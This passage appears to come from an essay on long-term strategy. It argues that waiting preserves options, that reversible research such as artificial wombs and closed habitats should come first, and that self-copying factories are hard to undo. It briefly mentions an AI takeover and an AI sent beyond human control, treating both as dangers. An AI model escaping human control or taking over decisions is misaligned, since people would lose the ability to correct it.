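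Waiting leaves the decision to people who may know more. But *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* warns that this is worth little if indifferent or malicious agents end up deciding, and after a takeover the AI would decide. A planner can keep some of the advantage of waiting by doing the reversible work first. Research on artificial wombs and closed habitats would be useful even if no ship ever left, but self-copying factories and an AI sent beyond human control would be very hard to take back.
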